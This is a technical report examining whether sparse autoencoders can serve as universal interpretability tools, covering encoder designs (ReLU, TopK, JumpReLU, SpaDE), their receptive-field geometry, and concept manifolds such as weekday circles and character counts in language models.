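# Limits of sparse autoencoders and related feature-finding methods as universal tools across AI architectures

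## How sparse autoencoders work and what it would mean for them to be universal

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what a trained network computes by examining its internal workings as well as its outputs. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs on their language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a component that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that strengthening this component steered the model's text towards the bridge. Others have applied the method to image models and protein models. Researchers disagree about whether one such tool could work for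 every network, and the answer depends a good deal on how networks store concepts.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. An image model has an activation for each patch of the image. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, has 768 numbers per token. Researchers can treat such a list as an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions, which is why they describe activations in terms of directions, angles and shapes.

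Some numbers, or neurons, stand for a single concept, but this seems to be rare in language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this by combining two ideas.

The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space and adds the directions together. If concept 1 is present with strength f₁ and concept 2 with strength f₂, the activation is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where w₁ and w₂ are their directions. Part of Elhage and colleagues' argument for this is that networks consist mostly of linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, while a concept stored in some other form would take several layers to extract.

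The other idea is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, so when one concept is present, others look faintly present too. Interference does little harm if concepts are sparse, meaning that each occurs on few inputs, because two overlapping concepts then rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions.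 At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A case with three concepts in two dimensions shows when concepts that share dimensions can be recovered. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with colours, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate the case where the three directions lie 120° apart. If only one concept is present, measuring along its direction gives the right strength. Measuring along the other two gives negative values, which are set to zero, so recovery is exact. If all three are present equally, their directions cancel and the activation is zero. The activation is also zero when no concept is present, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

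The linear representation hypothesis is popular but loosely defined. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, and a good part of that literature invokes it mainly to justify a linear method. They distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has apparent counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which seem to lie on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because it allows for features that are not directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses.

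Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset at a time. A network trained on records of the board game Othello illustrates why. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to activations, distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers trained probes to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" instead, accuracy reached 99%. The network stored the board linearly, but in terms of whose piece was on each square rather than its colour.

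### The equations

If activations are sums of a few directions, then interpreting an activation means finding which directions went into it and how strongly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a generative model of activations, meaning an explicit assumption about what they consist of, and treats the SAE as the inverse of that model. Nobody knows the directions in advance, so the SAE has to learn them from a large sample of activations.

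For an activation x of n numbers, an SAE with m atoms computes

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W and the bias b turn x into m pre-activations, one per atom, and the nonlinearity σ sets most of them to zero. The resulting code z lists m latents, which give the strength of each atom. The second line is the decoder, which is linear. It multiplies each atom (a column of D) by its latent, sums the results, and adds a fixed offset c. The dictionary has many more atoms than the activation has dimensions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used 131,072 atoms in one set of comparisons on GPT-2 small, about 170 for every dimension, and 16 million on GPT-4. The experimenter chooses the number of atoms, so it is not a count of the network's concepts.

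Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make this quantity small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(z) penalizes activity in the code, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Activating more atoms generally allows a closer reconstruction but increases the penalty.

SAEs differ mainly in σ, which has three standard choices. ReLU(v) = max(0, v) sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It is usually paired with the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents. This penalty falls when latents get smaller as well as when fewer are active, so training shrinks values that ought to stay large. Designers also have to hold each atom at a fixed length or weight the penalty by that length. Otherwise, training could lower the loss without changing the reconstruction by halving every latent and doubling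 every atom.

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. The experimenter therefore chooses the number of active latents directly, and the loss needs no sparsity penalty.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) brought JumpReLU to SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ and outputs the pre-activation v if v exceeds θ, and zero otherwise. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is about 2 when its concept is present and about 0.3 when it is absent. ReLU lets the 0.3 through as a false positive. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes it but also reduces the 2 to 1.5. A threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 and leaves the 2 unchanged. The training penalty is L0, the number of active latents. Because this number changes in jumps, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope from pre-activations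 close to the threshold.

### One activation, three atoms

In this example, the atoms are the three directions 120° apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). The rows of W are the same vectors, b and c are zero, and the input activation is x = (1, 1).

The inner products of x with the three rows give pre-activations of 1, 0.366 and −1.366. ReLU sets the negative one to zero, which gives the code z = (1, 0.366, 0). The decoder then outputs 1·d₁ + 0.366·d₂ = (0.817, 0.317), and the squared error is 0.183² + 0.683² = 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the L1 penalty adds 0.137, for a loss of 0.637. TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 would both keep only the first latent and reconstruct (1, 0), which doubles the squared error to 1.

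A better code exists with the same two atoms active, since 1.577·d₁ + 1.155·d₂ equals (1, 1) exactly. The encoder does not produce this code because it computes each latent in one pass, and the overlap between the atoms distorts both values. Training could improve W for this input but not for all inputs at once. The right value for the first latent is x₁ + 0.577x₂ when the second atom is also active and x₁ − 0.577x₂ when the third one is, and a single row of W can implement only one of those formulas.

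The older approach, sparse coding, searches for the best code separately for every input. Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced it in 1996, and on natural images it yielded atoms resembling small wavelets. SAEs approximate sparse coding by replacing the search with a one-layer encoder. They were used earlier for denoising and anomaly detection, as *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) recounts. The TopK rule dates to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), a decade before its use on large language models.

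Two relatives of the SAE change what the code has to reproduce. A transcoder takes the input of one of the network's feed-forward sublayers and predicts that sublayer's output, so it approximates a computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. The transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) otherwise keep the SAE's form, with one decoder direction per latent. A crosscoder, the subject of *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), computes one shared code from several layers or models and reconstructs all of them, with one direction per latent in each. Lindsey and colleagues found that a latent's directions often drift from layer to layer. Within a layer, however, both methods still represent a feature as a single direction with a strength, so they inherit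 any problems caused by that assumption.

### Three meanings of "universal"

The modest claim, applicability, is that one can train an SAE on any network. This is nearly true by construction, since the method needs only lists of numbers. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), for example, applies TopK SAEs to the outputs of image models with the equations above almost unchanged. But applicability establishes little, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, an SAE still returns a reconstruction when the network's features violate the method's assumptions.

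Recovery is the much stronger claim that the atoms are the units the network itself works with. Shi and colleagues list five assumptions behind it: features are linear, each needs only one dimension, few are active at once, each sits within a single layer, and the data are enough to single out one dictionary. Good reconstruction does not establish any of this. Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case in which an SAE has infinitely many atoms. These could cover the whole space, so the SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one atom at a time and still reveal no structure. Real dictionaries also leave information out. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their 16-million-atom SAE, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Even a reliably extracted concept may play no part in what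 the network does next. Lee and colleagues note that showing that the network uses a concept requires an intervention, in which one changes the concept and checks the output.

Another claim, more about the networks than the tool, is that separately trained networks come to represent the same features. Elhage and colleagues called this "universality", citing analogous neurons that researchers had found in different networks. This claim and the claim that SAEs recover a network's features don't imply each other. Two networks might share a concept that no standard SAE isolates, and two SAEs with the same bias might extract matching atoms from networks that have less in common than the match suggests.

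Most of the dispute is about recovery. The encoders look similar by the usual measures. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs of about 131,000 atoms on Google's Gemma 2 9B and found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as faithfully as TopK at equal sparsity, with latents that were about equally interpretable. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scores miss the important difference, because an encoder isolates a concept only if the concept's layout fits the shape of its latents' receptive fields, the regions of activation space where a latent is above zero. Two SAEs with similar scores can then find different concepts, and the paper says its findings "challenge the idea of a universal SAE". A companion article by Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), concludes more cautiously that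 there may be no single best SAE for all contexts unless its design builds in enough of the relevant properties of the data, which leaves room for a more general design than the present three.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE's dictionary can still be useful when the SAE doesn't match the geometry of the activations, because an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, whatever it is. The mismatch does make the dictionary less organised, since a concept that varies along a curve may be split across many atoms. On this view, an SAE can recover a concept partially, and studying groups of atoms may reveal more of it than inspecting them one at a time.

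The word "architecture" is another source of confusion because it has two meanings. Hindupur and colleagues mostly use it for the SAE's own encoder, while elsewhere in machine learning it means the design of the network under study, such as a transformer or a state-space model (which carries information from token to token in a running memory). This report calls the first *encoder design*, such as ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU, and the second *model architecture*. An encoder design can fit badly within a single transformer if that transformer stores one concept along a straight line and another around a circle. Evidence about encoder designs does not settle whether changing the model architecture makes the fit worse.

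## Why each encoder design can find only some concepts

Hindupur and colleagues base their argument against a universal SAE on the nonlinearity σ, which restricts the shapes a latent's receptive field can take.

### From the nonlinearity to the receptive field

ReLU and TopK are both projections. Each takes a list of pre-activations v and returns the point π in some allowed set S that minimises ‖π − v‖². For ReLU, S contains every list with no negative entries. For TopK, which in practice usually includes a ReLU, S contains every list with no negative entries and at most k nonzero ones. Hindupur and colleagues write JumpReLU as ReLU(v − θ) plus θ times a step function, which is 1 above the threshold θ and 0 below it. After a shift, the step function is also a projection, onto the corners of a cube.

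Training an SAE then amounts to two nested optimisation problems. The outer problem is ordinary sparse coding, which looks for a dictionary and sparse codes that reconstruct the activations. The inner problem restricts the codes to those the encoder can produce, which are projections of Wx + b onto S. This restriction rules out some solutions that sparse coding allows, and which ones it rules out depends on S. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives a similar account, but derives all three nonlinearities from penalties on the code. It treats the encoder as a single step of an iterative sparse-coding algorithm, with learned weights that partly compensate for stopping after one step.

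The encoder's equation determines the shape of a latent's receptive field, the set of inputs that activate it. A ReLU latent is active where wᵢ·x + bᵢ > 0, with wᵢ the latent's row of W, so its receptive field is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU shifts the boundary to wᵢ·x + bᵢ = θᵢ but keeps it flat. A TopK latent is active only if its pre-activation is among the k largest, so its receptive field also depends on the other latents. If the encoder has no biases, doubling x doubles every pre-activation and leaves their ranking unchanged, so only the direction of x matters. The receptive field is then a union of pyramid-shaped wedges with their tips at the origin.

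Hindupur and colleagues call the link between encoders and concepts a duality. One can start from an encoder and work out which layout of concepts would suit it, or start from a layout and design an encoder for it. The table below gives the layout they found to suit each existing encoder, along with SpaDE, an encoder they designed to suit a particular layout. "Dimension" here means intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways a concept's activations vary. It matters for TopK because TopK allows every input the same number of active latents, but a concept that varies in 30 ways needs about 30 and one that varies in two ways needs about two.

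| Encoder design | Receptive field of one latent | Layout of concepts that suits it | Concepts that no flat boundary isolates | Concepts of unequal dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Half-space | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Fails | Copes |
| JumpReLU | Half-space | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Fails | Copes |
| TopK without biases | Union of wedges from the origin | Each concept has its own range of directions, and all have the same dimension | Copes in part | Fails |
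| SpaDE | Union of flat-sided regions around a point | Concepts lie at a distance from one another | Copes | Copes |

The condition in the TopK row, separation by angle, applies to encoders that don't give each latent its own bias. Many implementations subtract one shared offset from x before encoding, which only moves the tips of the wedges to another point. Individual biases change the shape of the regions. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) proves that the regions of a TopK encoder with individual biases form a power diagram, in which each latent has a centre and a weight. To find which latents a point activates, take its squared distance to each centre, subtract that latent's weight, and choose the k smallest results. These regions depend on the length of x as well as its direction, so a weaker condition than separation by angle can be enough.

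Researchers have also relaxed the requirement of equal dimension. BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a batch of inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes how researchers convert it after training into a JumpReLU encoder with one threshold for all latents. Its receptive fields are then half-spaces, so it is more flexible about dimension but, like JumpReLU, needs flat boundaries. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) instead uses sparsemax, a nonlinearity that SpaDE also uses, to let the number of active latents vary with each input.

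### Three clusters on a line

Suppose activations are single numbers and three concepts form tight clusters at 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU latent is active where wx + b > 0, which is a half-line. Every half-line that contains 2 also contains 1 or 3, so no ReLU latent can respond to the middle concept alone. The same is true of JumpReLU latents.

TopK without biases does even worse, because it can't isolate the outer concepts either. Its pre-activations are wᵢx, so for positive x their order is the order of the weights. TopK therefore selects the same latents at 1, 2 and 3, and only their strengths differ. Giving each latent its own bias solves this. With k = 1, weights of 1, 2 and 3, and biases of −0.5, −2 and −4.5, the second latent has the largest pre-activation exactly when x lies between 1.5 and 2.5.

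SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) solves the problem by measuring distance. Each latent has a prototype, a point wᵢ in activation space, and its pre-activation is vᵢ = −λ‖x − wᵢ‖², which rises as x gets closer to the prototype. Sparsemax then projects the pre-activations onto the probability simplex, the set of lists whose entries are non-negative and add up to one. This gives zᵢ = max(0, vᵢ − τ), where τ is the number that makes the latents sum to one.

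With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 2, the squared distances at x = 2 are 1, 0 and 1. The pre-activations are −2, 0 and −2, and τ is −1, which gives the code (0, 1, 0). The codes at 1 and 3 are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so each concept has its own latent. Between clusters the code is mixed, for example (0, 0.7, 0.3) at x = 2.4. The middle latent is active on a bounded interval, from 1.25 to 2.75, which narrows towards 1.5 to 2.5 as λ increases.

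The number of active latents also adapts to the input. Only one latent is active when the activation x is close to one prototype and far from the rest, but many can be active when x is at similar distances from many prototypes, which is necessary for representing a high-dimensional concept. During training, a penalty on each latent's value times the squared distance between its prototype and x pulls the prototypes towards the data. The latents always sum to one, so this penalty can't shrink them all together as an L1 penalty does.

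SpaDE uses squared distances, but Hindupur and colleagues show that the squared length of the input x cancels inside sparsemax, so for any given set of active latents SpaDE is exactly a ReLU encoder. The encoder's weights and biases change with the active set, which produces receptive fields that look curved but are made of flat pieces.

### Tests on clusters and on trained networks

To test the effect of flat boundaries, Hindupur and colleagues generated six clusters in a plane, 60° apart, with their centres alternately 1 and 3 units from the origin. The three inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer three, so no straight line separates an inner cluster from all the others. The researchers trained encoders with 128 latents and scored each latent by F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's active inputs that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of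 the concept's inputs on which the latent is active). A perfect F1 score is 1.

ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded about 0.5 on an inner one. A latent that covers the inner cluster and both of its outer neighbours scores 0.5, because its precision is one third and its recall is 1. A half-plane tilted to include only one neighbour would score about 0.67, so the ceiling of 0.5 is partly a result of training. TopK did rather poorly on both clusters, though its best latent captured the outer one well. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both.

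Reconstruction error was a poor indicator of whether an encoder had found the clusters. When many latents could be active, TopK had by far the lowest error because it had learned to use two latents as coordinate axes for the whole plane, which let it describe every point accurately without identifying any cluster.

To test the effect of unequal dimension, the researchers placed five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 and about the same total variance in each. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension. Setting k to 8 was enough for the smallest cluster, but error on the larger ones stayed high. The other three designs used more latents on the larger clusters and explained 80% of the variance for nearly all of them across settings. With one choice of settings, SpaDE activated about as many latents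 for each cluster as the cluster had dimensions.

These clusters were built to violate the encoders' assumptions, so the failures mainly confirm the geometric argument. Activations from trained networks are a better test of whether the geometry matters in practice. Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar resembling English, then trained SAEs with 256 latents on its 128-dimensional activations. Nouns, verbs and other parts of speech formed clusters that differed in dimension, and TopK needed a different k to reconstruct each of them well. SpaDE's best latents had F1 scores of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower scores, which peaked at different sparsity levels for different parts of speech. If anything, the comparison favored the other designs, because their scores are the best from a sweep of settings, while SpaDE kept the settings that had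 worked on the artificial clusters.

The largest test used DINOv2, an image model from Meta, on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. SpaDE had the most specialised latents in every class and scored a perfect F1 on four of them: tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), French horn and gas pump. It also found parts of objects, such as a dog's ears and snout. But SAEs usually have more latents than the activations have dimensions, and here each SAE had only 200 latents for 768-dimensional activations. The classes also never overlapped. Both choices probably suit SpaDE, which works much like clustering, so the result may not carry over to a large dictionary trained on varied data.

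SpaDE is not the best encoder for every task. Two of its designers took part in a later comparison, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), which tested eight encoder designs, including SpaDE and a variant of it, on OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on Othello games. The comparison detected illegal moves by measuring how far the network's representation shifts from one move to the next. The detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one, so guessing gives 0.5. It scored about 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 with the best design, the Gated SAE, which decides whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. The detector uses the whole code, so this result doesn't test whether single latents isolate concepts.

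### Concepts that need several latents

So far, we have counted an encoder as successful only if one latent matches one concept. In the example with clusters at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, a single ReLU latent cannot isolate the middle cluster, but two can. If one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5, both are active only around the middle cluster. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a general theory in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat a concept as a set of inputs and study when some set of latents are all active together on those inputs and no others.

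Their answer uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains a set of points. A single ReLU latent can separate a concept if and only if the concept's hull doesn't touch the hull of everything else. Several latents together can separate it if and only if its hull contains none of the other points, which is a much weaker requirement. The middle cluster fails the first test, because 2 lies between 1 and 3, but passes the second. A ring-shaped concept with another concept at its centre fails both, so no number of ReLU latents can separate it.

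Combining latents produced large gains on artificial data. For a cluster surrounded by others, F1 rose from 0.405 with the best single ReLU latent to 0.887 with seven, and from 0.441 with the best single TopK latent to 0.958 with three. The researchers then trained SAEs on DINOv3 activations for Imagenette images and on an OpenAI text model's representations of sentences from Yelp reviews, which they labelled by star rating. Combining five ReLU latents raised F1 for images of tench from 0.446 to 0.768, but combining three latents for one-star reviews raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590.

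Thirteen of the fifteen image and review classes had their best ReLU score with several latents, but for twelve of the fifteen, a single TopK latent gave the best score of either design. This fits the claim that competition makes receptive fields more flexible, since the competing latents add boundaries. Zhang and colleagues also show how that flexibility can go wrong, using an example with k = 2 and three latents whose pre-activations are 1, x + 2 and 2 − x. The first latent is active at x = −2 and x = 2 but not at x = 0, so it could respond to two unrelated concepts on either side of a third.

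An encoder may fail to learn a concept that it could represent. On partly overlapping artificial clusters, Zhang and colleagues got an error of 0.0142 with flat boundaries constructed by hand, while the best trained ReLU SAE had an error of 0.0235. So when a trained SAE misses a concept, the shape of its receptive fields may not be the reason.

The study also works in the other direction, from latents to concepts, using formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that groups objects by the attributes they share. For each concept, the researchers collected every latent that was active on all of its examples, then checked which other inputs activated the same set. On overlapping clusters with about two active latents per input, 59% of concepts in ReLU SAEs and 76% in TopK SAEs came out identical to another concept. With about 64 active latents, for roughly three quarters of concepts, the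 inputs that activated the set did not include all the examples of any other concept.

The same analysis produced a hierarchy that wasn't in the data. The region that described an inner cluster covered 92–95% of the cluster further out in the same direction, while the region that described the outer cluster covered 70–73% of the inner one. This is expected with half-planes, because a half-plane that includes an inner cluster tends to include whatever lies beyond it. A researcher who saw only the latents might conclude that the outer concept was a subcategory of the inner one.

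Zhang and colleagues found related mismatches in 36 SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They looked for the most specific latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with a given letter. That latent matched the letter closely in only 5% of cases. The latent for b, for instance, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and the learned concept was roughly "this letter near the start". TopK SAEs also missed many tokens because k other latents ranked above the letter's latent, even though its pre-activation was positive. Such mismatches are easy to see in this lexical task because its labels are exact, but they could go unnoticed with vaguer concepts.

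### The argument against a universal SAE

The case can be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. A latent isolates a concept only if its receptive field covers the concept's activations and little else.
2. The encoder design determines which shapes a receptive field can have.
3. Networks lay out concepts in different ways. Flat boundaries isolate some and not others, and concepts differ in dimension.
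4. No encoder design offers shapes that suit all of these layouts.

Therefore, no single encoder design isolates every concept in its own latent.

Hindupur and colleagues prove the part about shapes for ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK without individual biases, and SpaDE. The requirement that the receptive field match the concept is close to a definition of one latent isolating one concept. It does not cover groups of latents, so the results on combinations weaken the conclusion without contradicting the mathematics. In their companion article, Hindupur and colleagues write that, for a concept outside an encoder's geometric bounds, "the latent unit will never activate for it". This is too strong, because in the example on the line many ReLU latents are active on the middle cluster, but they are also active on a neighbouring cluster.

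Hindupur and colleagues cite fairly direct evidence that concepts in real networks vary in dimension, including work that finds truth along a single direction and refusal along several. Their evidence that flat boundaries fail inside real networks is more mixed. Their example of weekdays arranged in a circle is weak, because a straight cut can separate any one point on a circle from the others. Features whose meaning depends on magnitude are a better example, because a concept at medium strength lies between the weak and strong ones, so a single flat cut can't isolate it. The lower F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU on the grammar and image models are consistent with concepts of this kind, though imperfect training could also lower them.

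The claim that no design suits every layout is the weakest step in the argument. The proofs cover only a few designs, and an encoder with more layers could have receptive fields of almost any shape. Hindupur and colleagues compare the claim to impossibility results on disentanglement, the recovery of the separate factors behind a dataset, but they don't prove an impossibility result for all possible SAEs.

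Making an encoder more flexible can make its features less consistent. Budd and colleagues derive the most accurate autoencoder that is linear within each region of activation space. It groups activations into clusters and fits a separate set of axes to each one, adapting to the local dimension. But the first entry of its code then has unrelated meanings in different regions. SAEs have a larger error, but their atoms keep their meaning across regions. A universal encoder would need to combine this consistency with much more flexible boundaries between regions.

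Hindupur and colleagues don't offer SpaDE as that encoder. SpaDE works when Euclidean distance separates the concepts, but its latents may respond to several concepts when distance doesn't separate them. If the sparsity setting is too aggressive, its latents become too specialised, and in the test on six clusters SpaDE split one cluster in two. Geometric properties that the design ignores may also matter.

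Their experiments also covered only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas superposition involves activations that contain several concepts at once. Suppose one concept puts the activation at (3, 0), another puts it at (0, 3), and SpaDE has one prototype at each point. An activation with both concepts at full strength, (3, 3), is equally far from the two prototypes and gets the code (0.5, 0.5). So does (1.5, 1.5), where both are at half strength. Two ReLU latents along the axes would distinguish these cases, with codes (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). Extra prototypes could fix this, but a method built around separate clusters needs more of them as concepts combine. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a combination is a sum of concept directions, so it needs no extra latents.

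The argument does not involve model architecture. Both networks that Hindupur and colleagues studied were transformers, as are OthelloGPT and Gemma 2. Extending the conclusion to differences between architectures would take evidence that, for example, a recurrent model trained on the same data lays out the same concepts differently, and that the difference is large enough to change which encoder works best. Concepts within a single transformer may also differ from one another more than transformers differ from recurrent models, in which case choosing a new encoder for each architecture would not remove most of the mismatch between encoders and concepts.

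## What happens when a concept is a curve or a surface

Some concepts have ordered values, such as temperature, age or the days of the week. If activations change gradually as the value changes, they trace out a curve. Colour varies in more than one way, so it would give a surface. Researchers call these shapes concept manifolds. A bent manifold spans more dimensions than its intrinsic dimension. For example, one angle locates a point on a circle, but the circle spans a plane, so an SAE needs more than one atom to reconstruct it.

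### Curves and surfaces in language models

The best-known example is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to search for such shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped atoms that pointed in similar directions, then reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In both models, one group placed the days around a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months.

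Two unrelated one-dimensional features can also fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a criterion for genuinely two-dimensional features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or parts that never occur together, as different dog breeds might be. A circle doesn't split in either way, because knowing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible vertical ones. Out of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 atoms, those for days, months and years all ranked in the top 28 on a score based on this definition. But the researchers found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and they couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

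Bhalla and colleagues started from known concepts instead. They fed Meta's Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed in only one value, such as "They are {age} years old", and plotted the activations at layer 19. Temperatures and ages each formed a line from low to high, days formed a circle, and years formed a helix. About 900 colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl.

The most detailed case comes from Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains. The researchers averaged its activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, with six dimensions accounting for 95% of their variance.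 A linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985, so someone relying on the probe alone might have wrongly concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one direction would not be enough. First, if 150 counts lay on a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart or the activations for high counts would have to be enormous. Second, a curve can be rotated. The model compares the current count with the line width using attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One head rotates the count curve until each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, so the head responds most strongly when the line of text is nearly full. Linear operations on a single direction can only stretch or shift it, so they cannot produce this peak in the response.

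### How the shapes affect the output

For several of these manifolds, researchers have tested whether the network uses them by changing its activations. Deleting the six dimensions that represent the count from an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku greatly worsened its predictions only where the next token was a line break. Substituting a different count within those dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

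Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. However, the models were not very good at the task (Mistral solved 31 of 49 weekday problems).

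*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of moving an activation in Llama 3.1 8B from one value to another. When the activation moved along the fitted curve from one day to another, the model's preferred answer passed through the days in between, whereas moving it in a straight line tended to make the answer jump. The outputs' deviation from those the model gives without intervention was on average 2.8 times smaller along the curve. Results were similar for months, letters and ages. For ages, distances between the model's output distributions had a correlation of 0.999 with distances along the curve and 0.36 with straight-line distances.

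These experiments show that the manifolds carry information the model uses, but its computation may not follow the shape seen in a plot. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model represents the input month on a circle, but it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, instead of moving six steps around a circle of twelve. When the researchers copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never named a month. The sum is also stored on circles, but these repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, not every 12. This doesn't contradict the intervention by Engels and colleagues, which changed the input day.

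Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether models represent the days of the week on a continuous manifold. When they moved activations around the weekday circle at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly in between. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw came from layer 28, close to the output, where changing the activation changes token probabilities fairly directly.

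If points between days on the circle have meaning, some inputs should land there, and time of day is an obvious candidate. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this shift, but it was at most 6.3° for clock times, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute, whereas an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Sentences expressing uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps either, and mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle.

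I read this as fairly good evidence that the week consists of seven separate states that happen to stand in a ring.

The finding covers only weekdays, which are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave colour for future work. It matters for SAEs because it implies that a dictionary with one atom per day would have found the right units, even though the activations appear to form a circle when plotted. The character count looks more continuous. Probes for it are typically off by about five characters, so the model seems to blur neighbouring counts together.

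### When a few atoms are enough

To define success for an SAE, Bhalla and colleagues extend the linear representation hypothesis from directions to manifolds. They assume that an activation is a sum

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

where m₁ is a point on the first manifold, f₁ places that point in activation space, and only a few of the many manifolds contribute to any one activation. They call this an additive mixture of manifolds. If every manifold is a ray, meaning a fixed direction with varying strength, it reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They use it as a working assumption and don't claim that networks satisfy it.

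An SAE then captures a manifold with precision ε if a single group S of atoms satisfies

‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summing over the atoms i in S,

for every point x on the manifold. The group has to stay the same across the whole manifold and can contain no more atoms than the number of dimensions the manifold spans. For a circle, that means two.

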